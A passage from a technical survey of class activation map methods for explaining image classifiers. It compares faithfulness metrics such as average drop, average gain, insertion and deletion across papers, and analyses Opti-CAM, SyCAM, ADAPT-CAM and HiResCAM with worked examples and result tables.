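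Even on the same metric, results can vary greatly between papers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured an average drop on ImageNet of 46.56 per cent for Grad-CAM and 36.84 per cent for Grad-CAM++, a much smaller gap than Poppi and colleagues found. Eshghi and colleagues therefore compare numbers only between papers that used compatible protocols.

### Rankings that change with the test

Without known correct maps, researchers can't directly check whether a score is valid, but they can check whether it is consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared gradient maps, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), with an edge detector as a control. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, one at a time.

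When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best if the removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour, but SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient times input last. The edge detector, a control that doesn't use the network, therefore beat methods that do.

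They trace part of this to how removed pixels are filled in. The edge detector ranks areas of uniform colour as least relevant, and replacing these with the mean removes little information. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so methods that mark edges score badly when the most relevant pixels are removed first.

Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether different images lead to the same ranking of methods. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. It dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked more consistently than the real methods.

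The average scores over all 10,000 test images nevertheless had very narrow confidence intervals. A score can therefore identify the better method on average, for a given way of removing pixels, and still be a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues present their results, which come from a single network, as an illustration of what can go wrong. They recommend using several scores. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a benchmark, Meta-Rank, that compares methods across several settings.

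### Breast MRI, September 2026

The same dependence appears in medical imaging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) scored seven methods on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. Two of the methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout, show how strongly the transformer weights each patch of the image, regardless of class. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine these weights with class gradients. The other two were Grad-CAM, which averages the gradients, and HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

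They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with extreme black, extreme white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's computation, so no artificial colour enters the image. The deletion areas for the class-specific methods were as follows, with lower values better:

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
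|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout ranks first when the removed patches are filled with black, Grad-CAM ranks first when they are filled with white or the lowest intensity, and the two tie under attention masking. Grad-SAM and GMAR also change places. Only methods next to each other in the ranking swap, the confidence intervals of the top two overlap under every removal method, and HiResCAM is always last among the real methods. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on how the patches are removed.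 The GMAR values are also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.445 and 0.447 for the two versions of GMAR under attention masking.

The removal strategy has a larger effect on whether the test distinguishes a good map from a random one. With black filling, every method is within about 0.01 of the random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random, so a researcher who tried only this strategy could conclude that none of the methods worked. With attention masking, however, Grad-CAM's area is 0.176 below random.

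The comparison also depends on whether the maps are class-specific. To compare Grad-CAM more fairly with last-layer attention, Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than last-layer attention's 0.407. The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the 116 test scans, and the researchers leave open whether the ranking would hold for a stronger model.

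## Opti-CAM and the optimisation of channel weights, 2023–2026

*Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) keeps the basic CAM formula, a weighted sum of feature maps, but searches for the channel weights that give the masked image the highest logit. A score therefore guides the making of the map, whereas researchers usually compute a map first and score it afterwards. Like Score-CAM, the method uses feature maps as masks, and like extremal perturbations, it runs a separate optimisation for every image. Zhang and colleagues published the journal version in 2024.

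### The search for channel weights

Opti-CAM needs a trained network, an image $x$, a class $c$ and a choice of layer. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Each channel $k$ of the layer has an adjustable number $u_k$, and the program works through these steps:

1. Run the network on the image and store the feature maps $A^k$.
2. Turn the numbers $u_k$ into channel weights with softmax, which makes every weight positive and the total equal to 1.
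3. Add up the weighted feature maps, enlarge the sum to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
4. Multiply the image by this map, run the network on the masked image and record the logit of class $c$.
5. Backpropagate from the logit to $u$, move $u$ a little in the direction that raises the logit, and return to step 2.

The last step is gradient ascent, applied to $u$ alone. The whole search is

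$$u^{*}=\arg\max_u\;S_c\Big(x\odot n\Big(\mathrm{up}\Big(\sum_k\mathrm{softmax}(u)_kA^k\Big)\Big)\Big)$$

where "up" enlarges the sum and $n$ rescales it. The final map is the weighted sum of feature maps for $u^{*}$. Euranova's *muppet.explainers.opti cam*, an independent implementation, takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.

Grad-CAM computes one gradient, at the original image, and uses it to predict each channel's effect. Opti-CAM computes a new gradient for every masked image and uses it only to choose the next weights to try, so the network's actual response to the masked images determines the result.

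In the earlier two-channel example, the first channel has an activation of 4 in the top left corner and the second has an activation of 2 in the bottom right. Suppose the score of a masked image is the sum of the mask's values in these two corners. With equal weights of 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 in the first corner and 1 in the second. Rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1.5. These would be the final weights in Score-CAM, because masking the image with either feature map alone gives a score of 1.

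Opti-CAM continues from equal weights, where the derivative of the score is −0.5 for $u_1$ and 0.5 for $u_2$. If each step moves $u$ by 0.2 times the derivative, the score rises to 1.61, then 1.78, then 1.94. The highest possible score is 2, at weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Both corners of the weighted sum are then 4/3, and rescaling makes both fully visible. These weights have the same ratio as the class weights of 1 and 2 in the original CAM, so the two maps agree.

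### Why the maps spread out

The original CAM and Opti-CAM no longer agree if the corners contribute unequally to the score. Suppose the bottom right corner adds only a tenth as much as the other. In the original CAM, the weight of its channel would fall from 2 to 0.2, and the corner would appear a tenth as bright as the other. Opti-CAM would still give weights of 1/3 and 2/3, which make both corners equally bright, because fully revealing the bottom right corner raises the score from 1 to 1.1 without any penalty. A bright region in an Opti-CAM map therefore raises the score when it is visible, but its brightness does not measure by how much.

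Mask methods normally limit or penalise the visible area to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues consider such regularisation a complication and leave it out. They note in their slides that the resulting maps are more spread out.

Even a region with no effect on the score can stay bright or become brighter. Suppose the example has a third channel, with an activation of 2 in the top right corner, where there is only sky. If the search starts from equal weights, the sky has a brightness of 0.5. The score does not depend on the sky, so $u_3$ does not change. The search lowers $u_1$ and raises $u_2$, which reduces the largest value in the weighted sum. Rescaling by this smaller value raises the sky's brightness to 0.71.

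Restricting the search to channel weights rules out some bad masks. An Opti-CAM mask for the last layer of ResNet-50 is a smooth enlargement of a 7 × 7 grid, which is too coarse for fine patterns like the swirls that Fong and Vedaldi's optimiser added to a cup. A cell where no channel is active, like the bottom left corner in the example, also stays at the map's minimum.

The search adjusts 2,048 channel weights for a coarse grid of only 49 cells, so many different sets of weights can produce practically the same map. A large weight is therefore poor evidence that a particular channel is important.

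Softmax also excludes negative weights, which limits what the map can separate. Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 on both a boat and the dock beside it, and a second has an activation of 4 on the dock only. A CAM with weights of 1 and −1 gives the boat 4 and the dock 0. Opti-CAM's weights are positive and sum to 1, so the dock always gets 4 and the boat gets at most 4. The dock is therefore at least as bright as the boat, even if the dock lowers the boat score.

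### Average gain

Average drop and average increase favour Fake-CAM, the uninformative map that hides only one corner. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a third score, average gain. Torres Figueroa, one of the developers of Opti-CAM, defines it as

$$\mathrm{AG}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,o_n-y_n)}{1-y_n}$$

where $y_n$ and $o_n$ are the probabilities for the whole and the masked image, as before. The denominator is the largest rise that was possible. If masking raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.60, it achieves 0.20 of a possible 0.60, a gain of 33.3 per cent. If the probability for a second image falls, its gain is zero, and the average for the two is 16.7 per cent.

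In *Visual interpretability*, a set of slides by another member of the team, Sicre (2023) divides by $y_n$ instead. The rise from 0.40 to 0.60 would then count as 50 per cent, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.50 as 4,900 per cent. The two presentations give the same results for the transformer ViT-B, so they presumably used the same formula. All the reported gains are far below 100, which fits the denominator $1-y_n$ better. Sicre's formula also omits the division by the number of images, so the different denominator is probably another mistake.

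Average gain shows Fake-CAM's weakness because it measures how much the class probability rises. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM raises the probability for 46.0 per cent of images, slightly more often than Grad-CAM, but its average gain is only 1.6 per cent, compared with 17.6 per cent for Grad-CAM.

Average gain is very sensitive when the classifier is already confident. A rise in probability from 0.990 to 0.995 counts as a gain of 50 per cent, more than a rise from 0.40 to 0.60. An average gain of 70 per cent therefore does not mean that probabilities rose by 70 percentage points. The score also does not measure falls in probability, so it should be reported with average drop.

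### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues report these results for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet validation set, in per cent:

| Method | Average drop | Average gain | Average increase | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 1.6 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 17.6 | 44.4 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| LayerCAM | 15.6 | 15.0 | 38.8 | 67.0 | 14.2 |
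| Extremal perturbations | 38.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 68.8 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Opti-CAM was far ahead of the other real methods on the first three scores and behind all of them on insertion and deletion. On VGG-16 it had a similar lead, with an average drop of 1.3, an average gain of 71.2 and an average increase of 92.7. Its deletion score was 11.0, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 11.6, but its insertion score of 59.2 was again lower than Grad-CAM's 64.1.

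The team also tested vision transformers. These have no convolutional feature maps, but one can treat each of the numbers that a transformer computes for every patch as a channel, with the patches as cells. Torres Figueroa gives the scores for ViT-B together with computing times:

| Method | Average drop | Average gain | Average increase | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 69.4 | 2.5 | 12.4 | 0.14 |
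| Attention rollout | 42.1 | 5.6 | 20.9 | 0.02 |
| Score-CAM | 32.0 | 6.2 | 33.0 | 23.69 |
| Extremal perturbations | 28.8 | 6.2 | 24.4 | 133.52 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.6 | 18.0 | 90.1 | 16.05 |

Opti-CAM was faster than the other two methods that run the network on many masked images, but took about 115 times as long as Grad-CAM. If the times are per image, as their size suggests, mapping the 50,000 validation images one after another would take about nine days with Opti-CAM and two hours with Grad-CAM. On a second transformer, DeiT-B, Opti-CAM took 15.17 seconds and had an average drop of 0.9, an average gain of 26.0 and an average increase of 83.5.

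### Objects, boxes and background

Opti-CAM is no better than older methods at locating objects. On ResNet-50, the brightest point of its map fell on the object in 59.4 per cent of images, against 69.8 per cent for Grad-CAM. The boxes drawn from the two methods' maps overlapped the labelled ones about equally well, with an average localisation error (1 minus the overlap) of 64.8 per cent for Opti-CAM and 65.8 per cent for Grad-CAM.

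The transformer results suggest that Opti-CAM's maps often leave most of the image visible. On ViT-B, its localisation error was 54.6 per cent, close to the 54.0 of Fake-CAM, whose box covers the whole image. The energy pointing game, which measures the share of a map's brightness inside the labelled box, gave 28.7 per cent for Opti-CAM and 28.6 for Fake-CAM on ViT-B, and 28.8 and 28.7 on DeiT-B. Such maps would explain why the average drop was close to zero, and why the probability rose for 90 per cent of images on ViT-B with an average gain of only 18 per cent. That gain is far above Fake-CAM's 0.4, so the parts that Opti-CAM darkens affect the output.

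Zhang and colleagues argue that a faithful map need not fit the object, because networks also use the surroundings. They tested this on VGG-16 by using the labelled box itself as a map, then everything outside the box. They also split each method's map at the edge of the box and tested the two parts separately, with these results in per cent:

| What stays visible | Average drop | Average gain | Average increase |
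|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled box | 67.2 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Everything outside the box | 44.0 | 2.8 | 16.3 |
| Grad-CAM map | 15.0 | 15.3 | 40.4 |
| Grad-CAM map, inside the box | 72.6 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| Grad-CAM map, outside the box | 52.1 | 6.0 | 19.4 |
| Opti-CAM map | 1.4 | 66.3 | 92.5 |
| Opti-CAM map, inside the box | 62.5 | 8.7 | 18.6 |
| Opti-CAM map, outside the box | 34.8 | 25.8 | 47.1 |

The classifier's confidence fell more when it was given only the object than when it was given only the surroundings. This held for the unsplit image and for the maps of every method tested, so it is mainly a finding about VGG-16. If the surroundings alone can preserve over half of the original probability on average, a map that stays inside the box omits evidence the network can use.

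The experiment does not show how much of the original prediction came from the surroundings. Both tests add large dark areas with straight edges to the photograph, and a rectangular hole reveals the size and position of the missing object. The two regions may also differ in area. Repeating the study with blurred filling and regions of equal size would show how much the result depends on these details.

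The team's poster also shows maps for two medical images, a chest X-ray with pneumonia and an endoscopic picture of the pylorus, the outlet of the stomach. These examples show that the method can run on medical classifiers, but without scores or a doctor's judgement of the marked regions, they are not evidence that its maps are more accurate than Grad-CAM's.

### A better explanation or an easier image

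Zhang and colleagues claim that Opti-CAM largely outperforms other CAM methods on "the most relevant classification metrics", which are average drop, average gain and average increase. Each metric compares the class probability for the masked image with the probability for the original, and Opti-CAM chooses its weights to raise the class logit for that same masked image. Sicre acknowledges that the three scores are "aligned with our optimization objective". The good results therefore confirm that the optimisation works, but they are weaker evidence that the maps explain the classifier better, since Grad-CAM does not test masks when it computes its weights.

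Insertion and deletion are more independent tests because Opti-CAM does not optimise them, and it mostly did worse than its rivals on them. Zhang and colleagues reply that these scores favour small, compact maps. Sicre adds that the tests use images unlike those the network was trained on.

Sicre's objection applies equally to average drop, which also uses partly darkened photographs. The point about compact maps has some support, since extremal perturbations, a method that limits the visible area, had the best insertion score on ResNet-50. But *Making Sense of Dependence* found that insertion rewards spread-out maps, and Opti-CAM had the lowest insertion score of the real methods on that network.

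The two-corner example suggests another reason for the poor scores. Opti-CAM makes both corners equally bright even when one contributes ten times as much as the other, so the map doesn't show which corner to insert or delete first. If this happens in real networks, the scores reflect a genuine loss of information about which regions matter most.

A high score for the masked image also raises a more basic problem, because the map is meant to explain the output for the original photograph. On ResNet-50, the network was more confident about the masked version for 92.8 per cent of images. Suppose a boat's sail and the water each add 2 to the logit for "boat", and a dock subtracts 3. The original logit is 1, and hiding the dock raises it to 4. The optimised map would correctly show the sail and the water as evidence for "boat", but it would leave the dock as dark as irrelevant background, even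 though the dock had the largest single effect on the original score.

The mask may also create evidence for the class that is not in the image. A network can respond to the outline of the visible region or to the contrast between light and dark, and gradient ascent favours masks that raise the logit in this way. The coarse grid prevents fine patterns, but the mask can still form an outline that resembles an object, such as an oval that looks like a balloon.

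One useful control would be to run Opti-CAM for classes that do not appear in the photograph. If it could raise their scores about as much as that of the correct class, a large gain would be a poor guide to the evidence behind the original prediction. SEAMS, the mask method from 2026, instead optimises the mask to reproduce the original output, so it penalises a masked image as much for scoring too high as for scoring too low.

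### Two values for the same score

Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 is 14.2 per cent in the Opti-CAM results but 66.42 per cent in those of Poppi and colleagues, although both used the ImageNet validation set. Comparing more methods narrows down the possible causes:

| Method | Average drop, Poppi and colleagues | Average drop, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 13.5 |
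| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 17.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 14.2 |

The two teams' results for Fake-CAM are close, so a different version of the classifier or a different choice of images is unlikely to be the main cause of the discrepancy in their other results. But Fake-CAM hides very little of the image, so its results would be similar even if the teams hid larger areas in different ways.

For Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, Zhang and colleagues report values about half those of Poppi and colleagues. A general difference in masking could explain the gap. Programs usually subtract the average colour of the training images from a photograph before it enters the network. Multiplying by the map before this subtraction turns hidden areas black, while multiplying afterwards gives them the average colour, which may disturb the network less.

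This cannot be the whole explanation for Grad-CAM, whose value is lower by a factor of almost five. It is also far behind Grad-CAM++ in one set of results and slightly ahead in the other. The two teams probably computed the Grad-CAM maps differently, for instance from different layers, or from the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. The final steps could matter too. If a map has negative values, rescaling it without first applying the ReLU leaves its zero cells partly visible, so more of the photograph survives and the average drop is likely to be lower. The scores alone are not enough to determine which difference is responsible.

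*Towards Better Explanations* (2021) reports an average drop of 15.80 per cent for Grad-CAM on 1,000 ImageNet images, so the Opti-CAM team is not alone in reporting a low value. Comparisons within one table remain meaningful if the researchers treated every method alike, but the size of Opti-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM depends on details unrelated to Opti-CAM.

### Searching for a formula instead

Opti-CAM finds new weights for every image. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) introduced SyCAM, a program that searches for a formula to compute good weights for all images. The user chooses a score, such as average drop or deletion, and SyCAM looks for the formula that does best on it.

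SyCAM builds formulas from the averaged gradients of Grad-CAM, versions that keep only the largest 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them, and the channel scores of Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. It combines these by addition, multiplication and ReLU, starting with the shortest formulas. Three rounds produce more than 1,000 formulas, and a fourth would produce over a million. To save time, SyCAM discards a formula if it gets the same score as an earlier one on a small set of images. It then tests the rest on larger and larger sets, and keeps a formula only if it beats the best one so far on average and on at least half of the images.

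Luque-Cerpa and colleagues first tried SyCAM on VGG-16 with 2,510 PASCAL VOC images, aiming for a low average drop. When they allowed only gradients, the search found the ReLU of the averaged gradients, which they treat as equivalent to Grad-CAM++. This formula had an average drop of 20.5 per cent, compared with 30.4 for Grad-CAM. When they allowed all the building blocks, the best formula was the sum of the Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weights, at 15.6 per cent, only slightly better than Score-CAM alone at 16.2. The comparison slightly favours the new formula because the search selected it on the same images.

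The search is slow. Computing the deletion score of one formula on 4,000 images took about 18 minutes with ResNet-50, and Luque-Cerpa and colleagues ran each search for 6 or 24 hours. Once the search is over, computing a map takes no longer than computing its building blocks. The program can also find a separate formula for each predicted class, but repeating the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes is impractical.

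The choice of score matters more than the search procedure. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues chose formulas whose maps best matched the regions marked in chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. In their example, the resulting map matched the marked region better than Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did. They present this as a way to include expert knowledge, but point out that such scores assume the model bases its decision on the marked region. If the classifier relied on something else, such as a hospital's label in the corner, SyCAM would have selected the formula that best hid this fault.

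### Weights that adapt without optimisation

Other researchers have looked for ways to fit the weights to each image with less computation. *Decom-CAM* (2023) reduces a layer's activations to a few uncorrelated maps, masks the image with each and turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax. This is Score-CAM's procedure, but it runs the network far fewer times.

ADAPT-CAM, by Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, uses no masked images. It starts from the gradient of the class probability and reduces the influence of channels whose gradient is changing quickly, because such a gradient is a less reliable forecast. For channel $k$, let $E_k$ be the sum of the squared derivatives over all cells, and $Q_k$ the strength of the second derivatives, weighted by the activations. The first factor in the weight is approximately

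$$\alpha_k=\Big(1+\lambda\,\frac{Q_k}{E_k}\Big)^{-p}$$

Both $\lambda$ and $p$ come from the image itself. $\lambda$ is an average of the ratios $E_k/Q_k$ that gives more weight to channels with larger $E_k$, and $p$ is closer to 1 if a few channels have most of the gradient. For two channels with $E=(4,1)$ and $Q=(2,2)$, the formulas give $\lambda=1.52$ and $p=2/3$, and the factors are 0.69 and 0.39. The second channel loses more of its influence because its second derivatives are large compared with its gradient.

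The method multiplies this factor by the positive derivatives and by a measure of how much each activation stands out from its neighbours, then sums the products over each channel. It ranks the channels by these sums and gradually weakens the lower-ranked ones. On ResNet-50, the channel in about 220th place keeps 37 per cent of its sum on average.

Sahar and colleagues tested ADAPT-CAM on 500 ImageNet images. On ResNet-50, its average drop was 19.1 per cent, against 41.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 54.1 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion score was 0.530, compared with 0.523 for Score-CAM, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score (0.012 or 0.013). On DINOv2, a vision transformer, its deletion score of 0.104 was much better than the 0.315 of RISE, the next best method. ADAPT-CAM does not choose its weights by testing masked images, so a low average drop is less certain in advance for it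 than for Opti-CAM.

Sahar and colleagues did not test Opti-CAM, and its average drop of 1.5 per cent on ResNet-50, reported elsewhere, cannot be compared directly with their results. Grad-CAM's average drop on the same network is 12.2 per cent in the Opti-CAM results and 54.1 per cent in theirs. On ViT-B, Grad-CAM's average drop is instead higher in the Opti-CAM results, at 69.4 per cent compared with 30.7 per cent, so no single correction would make the two sets of results comparable.

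Sahar and colleagues also claim that setting the parameters separately for each image improves the maps. In an ablation on DenseNet-121 with 250 images, fixing $p$ at 1 raised the average drop from 10.9 to 12.6 per cent, and fixing it at 0.1 raised it to 14.3. But the values of $p$ that the method chose for this network hardly varied between images, with a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.007. A constant of 0.785 would probably have worked just as well, so the experiment shows the benefit of choosing $p$ to suit the network, not of choosing it separately for each image.

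## What the CAM formula can get wrong, 2020–2026

Most CAM methods, from Grad-CAM to Opti-CAM, give each feature map a single weight and enlarge the weighted sum to the size of the image. This causes some errors that better weights cannot fix, because a network may use the same channel differently in different places, and a cell in a feature map may respond to distant pixels. Most of these methods also explain a single logit, which does not by itself determine the probability of the class.

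### When averaging erases the evidence

Suppose the last convolutional layer has only one feature map, and the score is its top left value minus its bottom right value:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=A_{11}-A_{22}=2$$

The derivative of the score is 1 in the top left cell, −1 in the bottom right and 0 in the other two. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives to a channel weight of 0, so its map is blank even though the score is 2. No other channel weight would help. A positive weight makes the top left and bottom right cells bright, although the bottom right one lowers the score, and a negative weight leaves nothing after the ReLU.

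Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the channels:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\Big)$$

In the example, the product is 3 in the top left and −1 in the bottom right, and these add up to the score of 2. The ReLU then sets the −1 to 0, as it would in Grad-CAM.

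Draelos and Carin prove that multiplying each activation by its gradient and summing over channels gives an exact map for any network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The score in such a network is a sum of activations, each multiplied by its own weight, plus a bias. Each activation's gradient is therefore its weight, so each cell of the map, before the ReLU, equals what that cell adds to the score.

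The guarantee also covers networks with global average pooling before the fully connected layer, such as standard ResNets and DenseNets. But in these networks, averaging the derivatives changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map for the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50.

HiResCAM has no guarantee for earlier layers, or for networks like VGG-16 that end in several fully connected layers. In these cases it is gradient times input applied to a feature map instead of the photograph, and it also fails when the score is saturated.

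To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They report that HiResCAM's distance from "the locations the model used" was zero for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes, while Grad-CAM's was always above zero. They computed those locations with the HiResCAM formula, so HiResCAM's distance is zero by definition, and Grad-CAM's measures only how far its map is from HiResCAM's.

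Draelos and Carin asked 42 crowd workers to compare 250 pairs of maps, and the workers did not know which method had made which map. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger in 71 per cent of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14 per cent. Most other classes showed the same tendency, but potted plants showed the reverse, with 22 per cent for Grad-CAM and 68 per cent for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also overlapped the objects slightly better on the ResNet variant, at 31.8 per cent against 29.1 for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM spreads beyond the evidence the network used, which happens to help in outlining objects.

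The same spreading can mislead doctors. In the HiResCAM paper's examples from a chest CT model, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might wrongly conclude that the model relied on areas outside the lungs, and reject it.

### Highlighting what the network cannot see

A small change to the example produces the opposite error. If the score is simply $A_{11}$, the average derivative is 1/4, and the Grad-CAM map is

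$$\tfrac14A=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right corner is now a third as bright as the top left, although the score ignores it.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied this error first in a network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set all the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so that half cannot affect the score. The filters and the other weights are random, with standard deviation $\tau$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell satisfies

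$$\mathbb E\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{Z'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{Z}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are the numbers of cells in a feature map before and after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of the image under the cell. The bound is the same for both halves. It is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, and it grows with the patch's brightness.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because it shows that Grad-CAM's formula allows it to highlight the unseen half, not that it favors that half. In this network, a channel's weight is proportional to the sum of that channel's random weights in the linear layer, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Before the ReLU, the value of an unseen cell is therefore positive in half of all random networks and negative in the other half. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes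 the average positive.

To test whether the error persists after training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16. They removed its last pooling layer, which left feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they held the weights for the lowest nine rows at zero while training the network on ImageNet. Cells in the upper five rows still respond to some pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24 per cent) cannot affect the output. The network's top-1 accuracy was 66.5 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the weights fixed at zero.

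They made two sets of 100 test images, each with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another from the same class, so that the lower photograph filled exactly the unseen area. For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal on top of another of the same kind, and cropped the pictures so that one animal was mostly in the unseen area.

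Their score is the length of the map's unseen part, treated as a list of numbers, divided by the length of the whole map. Zero is ideal, and a uniformly bright map would score about 49 per cent. The averages were:

| Method | STACK-MIX (%) | STACK-GEN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
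| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map. It takes its map from the main pattern in the activations and ignores the class. Opti-CAM did worst among the methods that explain a class. Hostility or careless tuning is unlikely to explain this result, since Sicre also helped develop Opti-CAM and the team adjusted its optimiser to reach a low average drop.

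Opti-CAM's objective explains why a low average drop did not prevent the error. Hiding an area that the network cannot use does not change the logit, so darkening that area in the map does not improve the objective. Average drop, average gain and average increase cannot detect the error for the same reason. A map could score perfectly on all three and still highlight an animal in that area.

The error in this experiment depends on a layer that has a separate weight for every location. With global average pooling, a channel has the same weight everywhere, so a network like ResNet-50 cannot ignore the lower part of its last feature maps in this way. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNets to future work. Their network is also an extreme case, since an ordinary VGG-16 has no area with weights of exactly zero. But an ordinary VGG-16 may well give a channel quite different weights in different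 places, and Grad-CAM would average these too.

HiResCAM got a perfect score but made a different mistake. Its maps were blank over the lowest 61 per cent of the image, although only 24 per cent was invisible to the network. It correctly gave zero to the nine unused rows of cells, but many of the pixels in the area those rows cover can still affect the output through cells higher up.

### Cells that respond to distant pixels

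Enlarging a map assumes that each cell represents the pixels it covers. In the modified VGG-16, the five rows of cells that the network uses cover the top 80 rows of pixels, but they can respond to pixels as far down as row 170. Pixels at the edge of that range probably have little influence, so the architecture alone doesn't show how large the error is in practice.

*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested the assumption in trained networks. It changed the photograph in small steps to push one cell's activations towards zero in every channel. Each step followed the gradient, and the pixel with the largest derivative changed by one brightness level out of 255. After up to 500 steps, the method recorded how much each pixel had changed and smoothed the result to map the pixels that influence the cell.

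When a ResNet-101 processed a photograph of a bear, some cells of the 7 × 7 grid depended mainly on a small part of the animal, such as an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and background. Of three face recognition networks, the shallowest kept a fairly close match between cells and pixels. In the two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the centre of the face. A CAM that highlighted such a cell would mark the forehead or the hair, even though the information came from around the nose.

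Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged maps are unreliable for deep networks. They present example images but no average over a dataset, so their evidence shows that the assumption can fail but not how often or by how much. Their test also measures which pixels an optimiser can use to silence a cell, and these may differ from the pixels that activated it.

They also used the same procedure to explain classifications, by lowering the logit of the correct class. They ran the deletion version of ROAD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, where a higher score means that the prediction fails faster. With the top 10 per cent of pixels removed, FAME scored 0.425 and Grad-CAM 0.267. At 50 per cent, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, with 2.256 against 2.167. FAME's early advantage may come partly from its design, since it identifies pixels whose alteration lowers the logit. HiResCAM's results matched Grad-CAM's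 to three decimal places, as expected for networks with pooling.

### Maps that change while the probabilities stay the same

As Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, adding the same function to every logit changes the gradients but not the probabilities. In a class activation map, one can do this by changing the class weights. The earlier example had two feature maps, with an activation of 4 in the top left corner of the first and 2 in the bottom right corner of the second. The weights were 1 and 2 for "boat", and 2 and 0 for "aeroplane". Subtracting 1 from both classes' weights for the first channel changes the boat map as follows:

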